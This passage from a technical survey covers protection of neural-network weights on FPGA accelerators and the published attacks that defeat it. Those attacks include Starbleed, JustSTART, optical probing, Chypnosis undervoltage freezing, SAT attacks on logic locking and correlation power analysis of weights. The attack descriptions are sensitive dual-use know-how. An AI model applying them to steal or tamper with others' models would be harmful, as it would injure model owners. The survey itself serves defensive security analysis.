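Signing an answer, which lets the user check where it came from, takes 4.8 milliseconds. Hua and colleagues call this negligible, and it is for VGG, a large network that took about 63 milliseconds per image in their fastest 8-bit version. The smaller AlexNet took 4 milliseconds per image, so signing each answer would take longer than producing it.

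The prototype protects the weights from copying but not from tampering, because Hua and colleagues only simulated the tamper checks. An attacker can flip bits without knowing the key, as with a bitstream encrypted in plain counter mode. For example, if the memory holds a weight of 0.375 as 00110000, flipping the first encrypted bit changes the weight to 10110000, or −0.625. The host arranges the data in memory, so a malicious host knows which bit to flip.

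AMD's FPGAs also had no secure way for a remote user to confirm which circuit they were running, so Hua and colleagues describe the prototype mainly as a functional demonstration. They assume that nobody can observe the inside of the accelerator and exclude attacks that measure its power use or radio emissions, although a thief who has the board can make those measurements.

### Cheaper tamper checks

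To detect tampering, a chip stores a tag with each block of data, like the tag on a GCM-encrypted bitstream, and checks it whenever it reads the block. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to the memory traffic. *SeDA*, by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, reduces this extra traffic by combining all the tags in a layer into one with XOR. The combined tags are small enough to stay on the chip.

XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could swap two blocks of weights without changing the combined tag. SeDA therefore computes each tag from the block's position as well as its contents. The chip can't check the combined tag until it has read the whole layer, so it may use altered weights before it detects the change. That is acceptable for a recogniser that outputs its answer only after the check is complete.

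Xuan and colleagues simulated SeDA on a server chip and a phone chip. It slowed the server chip by less than 1%, compared with 22% for protection in the style of Intel's SGX and 4.3% for the better version of MGX, a scheme from the GuardNN team. Xuan and colleagues didn't build SeDA on an FPGA, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 3% measured for GuardNN.

| Design | Protects against | Slowdown in inference | Evidence |
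|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | Copying | 0.2–3.1% | FPGA prototype |
| GuardNN with tamper checks | Copying and tampering | About 5% | Simulation |
| SeDA | Copying and tampering | Under 1% | Simulation |
| Conventional protection | Copying and tampering | 21–25% | Simulations by both teams |

SeDA also saves chip area by using one AES circuit where other designs use several. The circuit produces 16 bytes of stream at a time, and reusing the same 16 bytes for a whole block would be unsafe. Many values in a neural network are zero, so an attacker could assume that the most common encrypted value stands for zero and work out the stream from it. SeDA gives each 16-byte piece its own stream by combining the AES output with a different round key, one of the intermediate keys that AES derives from its main key.

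This seems to create a more serious weakness, which simulations of speed and area can't reveal. If two neighbouring pieces contain only zeros, their encrypted forms are identical to their streams. An attacker who XORs them cancels out the shared AES output and is left with the XOR of two consecutive round keys. For a 128-bit key, the public rule that links consecutive round keys is simple enough to reverse, so the attacker could calculate the main key and decrypt all the weights. Xuan and colleagues describe a variant for chips that need more streams, which mixes the memory address into the key, but the basic version appears to be exposed.

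Even sound encryption doesn't hide which addresses the chip reads and writes. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) explains how an attacker can work out a network's structure from these addresses. For example, the chip reads back the results it has just written whenever it starts a new layer, which shows where each layer begins, and the repeating pattern within a layer reveals the layer's size. Chips that compress their data by leaving out zeros are also vulnerable to an attacker who submits images with a single lit pixel and measures how much data the chip writes. This leak is probably minor for a traffic-sign recogniser, because many of them use published structures.

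### Models that work only with a key

An owner can also publish the weights in a form that works only on authorised hardware. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) call their version a Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN) in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. They train the network with a secret key as part of its calculations, put the key inside authorised chips and post the locked model on a public site.

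The key affects each artificial neuron's output. Suppose a key bit of 1 makes a neuron flip the sign of its sum, and the neuron passes on 0 whenever the result is negative. A neuron with a sum of −5 would then pass on 5 in an authorised chip and 0 in any other. The network learned its weights with these flips in place, so its outputs are badly wrong without them.

In tests on several networks and datasets, accuracy fell by 73.22% to 80.17% without the key. If these are percentage points, a model that is 90% accurate with the key would be 10% to 17% accurate without it, and random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair the locked model by training it further, and report that the lock resisted this attack.

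A customer who buys an authorised chip is a stronger attacker, because they can choose inputs and see the correct answers as well as download the locked weights. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses these inputs and outputs to recover HPNN's key bit by bit, combining algebra with machine learning. This replaces the infeasible task of guessing a 256-bit key all at once with 256 small problems. HPNN is therefore a poor choice for a product that anyone can buy.

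HPNN builds on logic locking, an older technique that adds key-dependent gates to a circuit so that a factory can't make working copies for itself. In *Logic Locking for Random Forests*, Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2025) applied logic locking to random-forest recognisers on an Intel FPGA. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether a value is below a threshold.

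Karn and colleagues put an XOR or XNOR gate after randomly chosen questions in a forest of decision trees and connected a key bit to each gate, so that a wrong bit reverses the answer to that question. In one tree, a wrong first bit sends the input to question 238 instead of question 1. They locked the final vote in the same way. With the right key, the forest gives the same results as it did before locking, and they describe the extra hardware as marginal.

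Karn and colleagues acknowledge that random locking of this kind is vulnerable to attacks with a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked design and a working chip. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different answers, and the attacker tries that input on the chip. This rules out every key that gives the wrong answer, often a huge number at once. The attacker repeats this until all the remaining keys give the same answer for every input. They list several countermeasures but leave them for future work.

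Bitstream encryption already hides the design from a thief, so logic locking on an FPGA matters mainly if that encryption fails. But a thief who has broken the encryption and holds a working board has everything needed for a SAT attack. The locking key also has to be stored outside the bitstream, because otherwise the thief gets it along with the design.

Locking can give an attacker a new way to tamper. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023), researchers searched for wrong keys whose predictable errors would act as a hidden malicious circuit. They found such keys for various accelerators and networks. The networks were small, though, and the researchers concede that the trigger isn't very stealthy.

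In *REDACTOR*, Baddour, Hedayatipour and Rezaei (2025) tried to protect an accelerator by leaving part of it out of the design sent to the factory. The factory makes a fixed chip with a small block of FPGA logic inside, and the owner later loads the missing circuit into that block as a bitstream, which acts as the key. The researchers hid four control modules this way, built two versions of each with different types of lookup table, and attacked all eight.

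The attack recovered seven of the eight bitstreams, in times ranging from 0.08 to 99 seconds. The one that took 99 seconds was 614 bits long, so a long key doesn't guarantee security. The attack on the eighth version timed out after six hours, but a real thief could let it run for weeks. That version also needed 145% more area and 105% more power than the original. In their conclusion, Baddour and colleagues say a different module survived, with only 33% more area, but in their results the attack breaks that module in 99 seconds. Their data therefore don't support the claim that it combined security with reasonable overhead. A whole FPGA has a far longer bitstream than these small blocks, so the attack may not work against a complete recogniser.

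### Weights made of metal

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Fang Li, 2025) proposes building a language model's weights permanently into a custom chip. Each weight becomes a fixed multiplier, so the chip has no weight memory to read. Li estimates that this raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to over $50,000.

The paper contains several versions of this estimate:

| Where in the paper | Ordinary software storage | Hardwired chip | Increase |
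|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | $2,000 | Over $50,000 | 25 times |
| Chart of extraction costs | $1,000 | Over $50,000 | 50 times or more |
| Security analysis | No equipment cost, under an hour | $500,000–2 million for equipment, or $5,000–10,000 a day to rent a laboratory | 50 to 500 times |

Li bases these figures on typical equipment prices and a 2011 paper about reverse-engineering chips. No such chip existed, so nobody could test the figures by attacking one. At the lowest rental price, the $50,000 would pay for ten days in a laboratory, but Li expects the work to take three to six months. Renting the laboratory every day for three months would cost about $450,000. If Li's other assumptions are right, $50,000 is probably too low for an attacker who takes the chip apart.

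Other attacks may be much cheaper. Li acknowledges that measuring power use might reduce the cost. The design also seems to allow an easier attack. The chip does most of the multiplication, while an ordinary computer calculates attention, which needs a growing memory of the text so far. The computer sends the first layer a list of 4,096 numbers, and the chip multiplies them by its weights and sends back some of the results. If the first number is 1 and the rest are 0, the results are the first row of the weights. An attacker who controls the computer could repeat this for each position and read those weights without special equipment. At 20 inputs a second, this would take about three and a half minutes. The attack works directly only on part of the first layer, but Li's estimate doesn't include it.

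The starting figure is also for a model stored without protection on a machine the attacker can already use. An owner choosing between protections would want to compare the custom chip with an encrypted model, which costs far more than $2,000 to steal if the encryption works. The custom chip would also cost the owner about $2–3 million in one-off manufacturing costs for each new model, though Li's design is mainly meant to save energy.

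The estimate doesn't apply to an FPGA, because its metal contains no weights for a thief to find by stripping it layer by layer. The thief needs the decrypted bitstream, and the cost of extraction depends mainly on how hard it is to get the key or read the configuration memory.

Circuit size is another obstacle. In Li's own FPGA tests, a small network with 16,384 weights used 11,309 lookup tables in a conventional design and 170,502 when fully hardwired, over three times what the chip had. Hardwiring does save space when both designs do all their multiplications at once, and a single neuron with 64 inputs needed 788 lookup tables instead of 1,425. But a conventional design can reuse the same multiplier, while a hardwired one needs a separate circuit for every weight. At about ten lookup tables per weight, the earlier example network of 25,450 parameters would need roughly 265,000 if fully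 hardwired.

Taalas, a chip start-up, brought out chips in 2026 based on the same idea of building a model into the silicon.

A related proposal, the secure weight module, would store a model's weights in memory that the owner can write only once, and run the model inside the same tamper-resistant case. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the module and reports that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among measures to protect advanced AI. Like GuardNN, it would accept only a few fixed commands. But its designers would also have to defend against attackers, including the best-funded governments, who open the case or measure its power use and radio emissions.

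Banks and other organisations already use sealed devices called hardware security modules to protect encryption keys. Gekker and colleagues say that these contain fairly simple FPGAs, and that fitting a powerful AI processor into such a case is much harder. They think a finished module is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop. The suggested limit of a 10% slowdown is a target, since nobody has built a module to measure. Users could still train a copy of the model on its answers, even if the module never leaked a weight. Gekker and colleagues regard that as an unsolved problem.

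## Laboratory attacks on the lock of commercial chips

Researchers have broken the bitstream protection of several commercial FPGA families. Some attacks exploit a mistake in the start-up procedure and need little more than a cable and a cheap circuit board. Others need a laboratory microscope that can image the circuits through the back of the chip. Most of the results concern Xilinx's older 7-Series, which includes the Artix-7 and Kintex-7, but a few apply to newer chips.

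### Starbleed: making the chip decrypt its own file

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) described an attack on Xilinx 7-Series chips known as Starbleed. Earlier attacks recovered Xilinx keys by measuring power use or shining light into the chip, which took costly equipment and a lot of skill. Starbleed needs access to one of the chip's configuration ports, such as the JTAG test connector, and a copy of the encrypted bitstream.

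The 7-Series encrypts bitstreams using AES in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, which works on blocks of 128 bits. After decrypting a block, the chip XORs the result with the encrypted version of the previous block. An attacker who flips one bit in an encrypted block therefore flips the same bit in the next block's decrypted contents. The altered block itself decrypts to nonsense, but this doesn't hinder the attack if the chip doesn't need that block's contents.

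A bitstream contains instructions to the chip as well as the circuit, and the design software always puts the same instructions in the same place. An attacker can therefore alter an instruction without being able to read it. In Starbleed, the altered instruction makes the chip write a piece of the decrypted circuit into a small register instead of the configuration memory.

The chip checks the file for alterations only after it has carried out the instructions. It then detects the change and resets itself. The reset clears almost everything, but not this register, which has to survive a reset because it normally holds the address of the next file to boot from. The attacker then reads the register through the configuration port.

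Each round reveals 32 bits and takes 7.9 milliseconds. A mid-sized Kintex-7 has a bitstream of 53.5 million bits, so Ender and colleagues needed about 1.7 million rounds, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes with a microcontroller development board. They estimated 18 minutes for a small chip and about 26 hours for a very large one.

The attacker never learns the AES key but can still forge encrypted files. By having the chip decrypt blocks of their choice, they can work out what a file must contain to decrypt into the circuit they want. The key for the final check is stored inside the encrypted file, so the attacker can replace that too. The chip would then accept an altered traffic-sign recogniser as genuine.

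The attack may not require physical access to the board. On many boards, a microcontroller loads the bitstream into the FPGA, and if that microcontroller is online, someone who hacks it can run the attack remotely. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) pointed this out when it announced the flaw.

Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after the researchers reported it, and agreed that it could not be patched without changing the silicon. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of the company's revenue at the time. Ender and colleagues suggested making the circuit harder to understand, or wiring the board so that the attack tends to trigger a reset and cut power to the key's battery-backed memory. They presented both as ways to make the attack harder, not as substitutes for working encryption.

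### A signature check that never starts

The newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips can also check an RSA signature. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) bypassed this check by fuzzing, which means sending a device huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for odd behaviour. They ran some 83 million tests on 7-Series and UltraScale+ chips over about two weeks. The test program that exposed this flaw tried 32,768 variations in 17 hours, and two of them started the chip even though the signature was invalid.

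The chip has to hold the whole circuit while it checks the signature. A separate buffer would take too much space, so the chip loads the circuit directly into the configuration memory, where it will later run. A command at the end of the file then starts the check. The signature doesn't cover that command, so an attacker can replace it with the ordinary startup commands. The chip then runs the circuit without checking the signature, even if the owner has burned the fuse that makes signatures compulsory.

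This lets an attacker replace the recogniser but not read an encrypted one. The same command also starts decryption, so an encrypted circuit stays encrypted and useless. Ender and colleagues tried to extend the attack to decryption and failed. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-20570*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates the attack as low in complexity, with no effect on confidentiality. SecurityWeek reported that AMD told customers it didn't believe the flaw exposed bitstreams or AES keys.

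The owner can block this attack, though the silicon can't be patched here either. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), the vulnerable chips are those that use RSA signatures without enforcing encryption. AMD recommends burning the fuse that makes the chip refuse unencrypted files. The encryption key doesn't have to be secret for this purpose, because the chip can't decrypt anything until it receives the command that also starts the signature check.

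Owners who publish their model are the most likely to have left this gap open, because they see no reason to encrypt the model. Those who encrypt but don't sign are exposed to a different attack. In 2024, Ender and colleagues found that UltraScale+ chips also carry out some instructions before checking them, as in Starbleed, although an extra checksum every eight words makes it hard to extract the contents. Requiring a signature prevents that attack and requiring encryption prevents JustSTART, so owners should burn both fuses. The 7-Series FPGAs have no signature check.

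Flaws in start-up software are easier to repair. In *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot*, Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2024) bypassed the RSA check on the Zynq-7000, a chip that combines 7-Series logic with processors. The flaw was in the loader that Xilinx supplies, so a corrected loader fixes it. Owners of products already in use still have to install the new loader and make sure their chips reject the old one, which has a valid signature.

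### Reading a chip through its back

Even a chip that follows its start-up procedure perfectly has to hold the decrypted circuit and the keys somewhere. Metal wiring covers the front of the silicon but not the back, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. Many high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, so removing the lid or heatsink exposes the back. In optical probing, the attacker shines a laser or a strong lamp through the back at a transistor and measures the reflection, which changes slightly with the transistor's electrical state.

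Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used optical probing to attack bitstream encryption on a Kintex-7. They located the wires that carry the bitstream just after the chip decrypts it and read the data there, so they didn't need the key.

The following year, in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2018) read the key itself by heating the battery-backed key memory of an UltraScale chip with a laser. Heating a memory cell slightly changes the current it draws, and the change depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. They recovered the full 256-bit AES key in a single measurement. The rest of the chip was switched off, so none of its defences could respond. Without power, it couldn't erase the key, which is the ability that is supposed to make battery-backed memory safer than fuses.

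### Chypnosis: freezing a running chip

Reading a register with a laser takes far longer than a clock cycle, and a working circuit may change the register millions of times a second, so the attacker has to stop the clock. Secure designs often generate the clock inside the chip, where an attacker can't simply disconnect it, and use sensors that erase secrets if the clock stops.

Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, stopped the clock by lowering the supply voltage. Transistors need a certain voltage to switch, but a memory cell can hold its value at a lower one. The chips normally ran at 1 volt. At 0.64 volts on an Artix-7 and about 0.56 volts on a Kintex-7, all switching stopped, but the registers kept their contents. An attacker can keep the chip in this state for as long as they need.

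The chip's voltage alarm went off when the researchers lowered the voltage over 400 microseconds, but not when they lowered it over 80. The clock sensors detected that the clock had stopped, but they couldn't erase the secret because the circuit for overwriting it with random data no longer worked at the lower voltage.

The team then read the frozen chips in two ways. With a failure-analysis microscope, they could tell whether a register held a 0 or a 1, at about 35 minutes per bit. They also sent radio-frequency waves into the chip's power supply and measured the reflections, which depend slightly on what the registers hold. The second method needs a network analyser, a laboratory instrument, but no access to the back of the silicon. After 20,000 practice measurements with known values, they recovered one byte of an AES key. The encryption circuit had split the key into three random-looking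 parts to defeat power measurements, but the team could read all three from the frozen chip.

The researchers extracted these secrets from circuits they had loaded into the FPGA themselves. They didn't recover the chip's bitstream key or an encrypted bitstream. At 35 minutes per bit, reading the roughly 204,000 bits of the small 25,450-parameter network described earlier would take more than 13 years, while reading a 256-bit key would take about six days. The attack is therefore most useful against designs that keep a key in the FPGA's logic while the model runs, as a memory-encryption scheme like GuardNN must.

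In its September 2025 security bulletin, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD advises customers worried about the attack to add a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset to their circuit. This kind of reset clears registers without waiting for a clock tick. The researchers had tested this defence and found it effective, but AMD hadn't confirmed this.

This protection held for about a year, until Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues got past it in September 2026 by cooling the chip (*Chypothermia*, 2026). In liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, the clock generator and the sensors stop working while the digital memory keeps its data. Because a temperature sensor could detect such cold, they also developed a milder attack. They kept the chip above −40 °C, cold enough to slow the clock sensor, and then dropped the voltage before the sensor could respond. An owner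 can't easily set the temperature alarm to catch this without causing false alarms in cold regions.

The researchers tested how cold affects a Spartan-7, a Zynq UltraScale+ and a flash-based PolarFire chip from Microchip. They also stopped the clock of an encryption circuit in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, without triggering the erasure of its key. They assume that the attacker can then read the frozen registers with a laser. As a remedy, they propose a sensor that heats itself to stay within its normal temperature range. The sensor withstood the attack in their tests.

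### Leakback CRC and the internal configuration port

Two attacks from 2026 are more direct ways to steal the whole model. Radiation can flip bits in an FPGA's configuration memory and so change the circuit. Some safety rules require protection against this, and 7-Series chips have a built-in feature that checks for such changes by repeatedly reading the memory and comparing a checksum. The memory holds the decrypted circuit, so every check sends it unencrypted across the chip's internal wires.

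In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) optically probed those wires and reconstructed the complete circuit from an encrypted bitstream. They couldn't recover data that changes while the circuit runs, because the checksum doesn't cover it.

This attack could reverse the usual advantage of building weights into the wiring, which makes them hard to find in the chip's memories. Wired-in weights are part of the circuit, so the attack captures all of them. It may miss weights in block RAM if the checksum skips that memory because its contents can change. Leaving the checksum off would presumably prevent the attack, but a stray particle could then alter the recogniser unnoticed.

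The other attack defeats a workaround that Ender and colleagues recommended for new designs after finding Starbleed. They proposed decrypting bitstreams in the FPGA's reconfigurable logic instead of its fixed circuitry, so that the owner could update the decryptor if someone found a flaw in it. The chip would first load a small, signed decryption circuit, which would then decrypt the main design and load it through the internal configuration port. The workaround suited the Zynq-7000, which can check signatures, but not the plain 7-Series.

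The decrypted design still has to cross the internal configuration port. AMD's bulletin *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2 September 2026) reports that Antonio Saavedra, who also worked on Leakback CRC, read the design there by optical probing on an Artix-7. AMD believes the same attack would work in principle on other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 chips that decrypt in this way. The bulletin doesn't give the time or cost, so it's hard to compare the attack with the others.

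### Which chips the results apply to

| Attack | Shown on | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Remedy for chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbleed | 7-Series; partly Virtex-6 | Configuration port, encrypted file, cheap board | Whole bitstream; can also forge one | None in the chip |
| JustSTART | UltraScale+ | Ability to change the file the chip loads | Can run an unapproved circuit | Fuse that enforces encryption |
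| Laser heating | UltraScale | Failure-analysis equipment | AES key from battery-backed memory | Keep attackers away from the chip |
| Chypnosis | Artix-7, Kintex-7 | Control of the supply voltage, plus a microscope or network analyser | Register contents | Asynchronous reset, since beaten with cooling |
| Leakback CRC | 7-Series | Failure-analysis equipment | Whole circuit | Keep attackers away from the chip |
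| Configuration port | Artix-7 | Failure-analysis equipment | Circuits decrypted in the FPGA's logic | Keep attackers away from the chip |

Most attacks that recover a whole encrypted bitstream are so far limited to the older families. The laser attack on UltraScale's battery-backed memory is an exception, because it recovers the AES key, which can decrypt the bitstream. On the Virtex-6, which came before the 7-Series, Starbleed misses two bits in every 32, though Ender and colleagues suggested in 2024 that other registers might supply them. No one has published a demonstration of Leakback CRC or the configuration-port attack on anything newer than the 7-Series.

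Newer chips may also be vulnerable to freezing. When AMD last updated its Chypnosis bulletin, in December 2025, it was still investigating nearly all of its newer families, including UltraScale+ and Versal. The Chypothermia results suggest that chips with smaller transistors, and chips from another manufacturer, can also be frozen. Smaller transistors should be harder to tell apart with infrared light, but that only makes the reading slower or less reliable. None of these experiments used a Versal chip, so they don't show how well one would resist.

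### Where AMD draws the line

AMD doesn't plan to fix the optical attacks on the 7-Series. Its *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) describes the attack as "outside of the threat model" for these chips and advises customers to keep their systems closed except for maintenance. In September, AMD took the same position on the configuration port. For products at higher risk, it suggested enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering, or potting, which embeds the electronics in hard resin to make the chip difficult to uncover.

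This position is reasonable because someone with enough money can break any chip, so a manufacturer has to say where its protection ends. Most thieves don't own a failure-analysis microscope, and few would use one to steal a traffic-sign recogniser when they could train their own on free photographs. An owner with a more valuable model can pay for a better enclosure, which would be a waste in the thousands of products that sit in locked server rooms. AMD also can't change the silicon in chips it has already sold.

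Bitstream encryption is meant to protect the file when someone else has the board. The equipment needed to attack it isn't so rare, and Khojasteh Dana and colleagues say that failure-analysis tools often rent for a few hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the six days needed to read a 256-bit key in a Chypnosis attack would cost about $45,000, plus the wages of a skilled microscope operator. That is too much to pay for one sign recogniser, but if every unit has the same key, reading it once unlocks them all.

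In September, AMD advised customers to treat bitstream confidentiality as no longer guaranteed once an attacker has physical possession of a 7-Series chip, whatever equipment the attacker has. This goes further than AMD's statement about backside access and is more realistic, because a thief can already use Starbleed to get the same bitstream without a microscope. The optical attacks matter on these chips mainly to owners who have blocked Starbleed, for instance by cutting off the configuration ports or decrypting in the FPGA's logic. The owner of a roadside recogniser on a 7-Series chip should assume that a competent thief can read and replace the model.

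The argument over the threat model matters more for newer chips. If AMD treats backside access as out of scope on those chips too, owners will have to build their own protection around the chip, even if its start-up checks are sound.

### A sensor bonded to the chip

In November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR parts, three versions of its second-generation Versal AI Edge chips meant to protect against attacks from the back. Each has a second piece of silicon bonded to the back of the main one. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, this protection die covers the whole back, senses physical attacks and stops the chip from booting if somebody damages or removes it. AMD mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but hasn't explained it. Presumably it prevents an attacker from replacing the protection die with a harmless copy.

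The French research institute CEA-Leti had already presented a shield for the back of secure chips in 2017, with a winding metal track that triggers erasure when someone disturbs it. Such shields have been expensive and usually custom-made. AMD's shielded chip has the same logic resources and footprint as the ordinary one, so a team can build its recogniser on a standard part now and switch later without repeating synthesis or placement.

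If it works as described, it would block the light that Leakback CRC and the configuration-port attack depend on. Chypnosis would be harder to block, since the network analyser reads the chip through its power supply. The TR parts have better detectors for sudden voltage changes, but detection wasn't enough in the Chypnosis experiments, because the chip also has to erase its secrets before the erasing circuits stop working.

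Nobody outside AMD can test the new parts' protection until samples arrive in the second half of 2027. AMD states that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. TechRadar notes that the product page has no public link to the documents that list those methods. The new parts do not protect chips already in use.

### From a bitstream back to a model

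A thief who has broken the encryption has a file that describes a circuit. They can load it into another chip of the same type and sell a working copy of the recogniser without understanding the circuit. If they can forge a file that the chip will accept, they can also replace the model with their own. But they need the weights themselves to retrain the original model, find images that fool it, or make a small change that nobody notices.

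To extract the weights, an attacker must first work out what each bit of the file controls. *F(PGA) Tour*, a 2018 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, explains that this was laborious because each type of chip has its own unpublished layout. An engineer had to compile a tiny design, change one detail, compile it again and compare the two files, thousands of times. The paper also reports that a tool meant to automate the decoding for Xilinx chips got large parts of it wrong.

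One author concluded that an FPGA was a good place to hide secrets. But someone has to work out the bitstream format only once for each type of chip, and anyone can then use the result. Much of the 7-Series format is now public. *Patching FPGAs* (2024), a study of how attackers can modify bitstreams, cites documentation of the format from an open project called Project X-Ray.

Decoding gives the thief a netlist, which describes the gates, the memories and the connections between them. If the weights are in block RAM, their values appear in the file as the memory's starting contents. The thief still has to work out their order and number format, but can test each guess by running the resulting network on a few images and comparing its outputs with the real chip's.

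The thief can recover wired-in weights, which aren't stored as numbers, by simulating the netlist on an ordinary computer. After finding the part that computes one neuron's sum, they can set one of its inputs to 1 and the rest to 0 to get that input's weight plus the neuron's constant. Setting every input to 0 gives the constant alone. Recovering the 784 weights of one hidden unit in the earlier example would take 785 simulated runs, which a computer could finish quickly. Finding the right part of the netlist is the slow step, though the network's repeated structure helps.

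Weights stored in memory outside the chip may have their own encryption, but if the owner put the key in the bitstream, a thief who decrypts the bitstream also gets that key.

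## Reading the weights from power use and radio emission

Encryption protects a model in storage and while it loads, but an ordinary FPGA circuit can't multiply encrypted weights. It needs the decrypted values, and its power use varies slightly with them. Someone who measures this variation may be able to work out the weights without breaking the encryption and, unlike in optical probing, without exposing the silicon. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, judged them too demanding for the systems of the time.

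A digital circuit uses much of its power switching bits between 0 and 1, so its power use at any moment depends partly on how many bits are changing. The changing current also gives off a faint radio signal. Power use, radio emission and timing are side channels, physical by-products of a computation that reveal something about it. An attacker can record power use by connecting an oscilloscope to a resistor in the chip's supply line, or radio emission by holding a small probe near the chip. A recording of one run, such as the classification of one image, is called a trace.

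Attackers can see some features in a trace, such as a burst of activity for each layer, but a single weight affects the power far too little to be visible. To find weights, they use correlation power analysis, a statistical method that cryptographers introduced in 2004 to extract encryption keys.

### A running sum that leaks

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the circuit does this one product at a time, it keeps a running sum *z* in a register:

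z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and w(i) is its weight. The attacker knows the inputs, having chosen the images, and wants the weights. To connect the sum with the power measurement, they need a leakage model, which predicts how much power the register uses at each step. Two simple ones are common:

- The Hamming weight is the number of 1s in the new sum, HW(z(i)).
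- The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change from the old sum to the new one, HW(z(i−1) ⊕ z(i)), where ⊕ stands for XOR.

The Hamming distance usually matches power use more closely than the Hamming weight, because a register uses power when its bits flip. When the sum goes from 15 to 16, the register changes from 01111 to 10000, so all five bits flip, but the Hamming weight of the new sum is only 1. The two models give the same value for the first product because the register starts at zero.

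Suppose the first weight is 3, and the attacker knows only that it is 3, 5 or 7. They give the chip four images whose first pixels have the values 1, 5, 9 and 11, and measure the power (in arbitrary units) when the first product enters the register. For each guess, they also calculate how many 1s the product would contain in binary. With an input of 5 and a guess of 3, for example, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which contains four 1s.

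| Input | Measured power | Predicted 1s if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 14.2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 11.8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no such relation. The guess of 3 has by far the highest correlation. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power the rest of the chip draws, as long as it stays constant, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. In practice that power varies, and attackers need hundreds or thousands of traces for the right guess to stand out.

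A guess of 6 would have tied with 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are 1. Such ties mostly affect the first weight in a sum. From the second weight on, the circuit adds the product to a sum the attacker has already worked out, so doubling the product usually changes how many bits of the new sum are 1.

The attacker finds the second weight in the same way, then the third, and so on to the end of the neuron. After finishing a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so finding the small example network's 25,450 parameters one at a time takes about 6.5 million guesses, which a computer can check quickly. Guessing all the parameters at once would be hopeless. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight. However, a wrong weight makes the later sums wrong too,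 so errors may spread.

### Recovering the architecture

Before guessing weights, an attacker has to know how many layers and neurons the network has, how many bits each weight has, and when the chip processes each weight. Most published attacks on weights assume the attacker already has this information, much of which leaks more easily than the weights do.

In *NNReArch* (2022), Luo, Duan and colleagues held a radio probe near an AMD FPGA running VTA, an open-source accelerator. The signal from a convolutional layer alternated between bursts of spikes and pauses. The accelerator handled 16 input channels at a time, so a layer with 256 channels produced 16 spikes per burst. Anyone who knew the accelerator's settings could therefore work out the number of channels by counting the spikes. *Guess My Weight* (2026) notes that timing can also reveal the activation function, which a neuron applies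 to its finished sum.

The attacker doesn't always need a probe. A circuit elsewhere on the same FPGA can sense the voltage, because signals travel more slowly through logic when the voltage drops. The usual sensor sends a clock edge down a long chain of logic and records how far it gets in one clock cycle. When the circuit running the model suddenly draws more current, the voltage drops and the edge doesn't get as far.

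In his doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Vincent Meyers (2026) used such sensors to attack accelerators built with FINN, the tool that produced the faster of the two traffic-sign circuits described earlier. FINN saves space by folding, or reusing the same hardware for several neurons. With 16 processing units, for instance, a layer of 64 neurons takes four rounds. Meyers trained a classifier on traces from one board and tested it on another of the same type. It identified the degree of folding in 98% to 100% of cases at room temperature, and in at least 93% when the second board was at 0, 40 or 70 °C.

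Counting neurons accurately depended heavily on knowing the folding. A classifier trained only on unfolded networks got the number of neurons right 44% of the time. When Meyers first identified the folding and then used a classifier made for it, he reached 100% in his example of fourfold folding. However, the classifier only had to choose between layers of 16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons, so the task was closer to recognising a network from a list than to measuring an unknown one.

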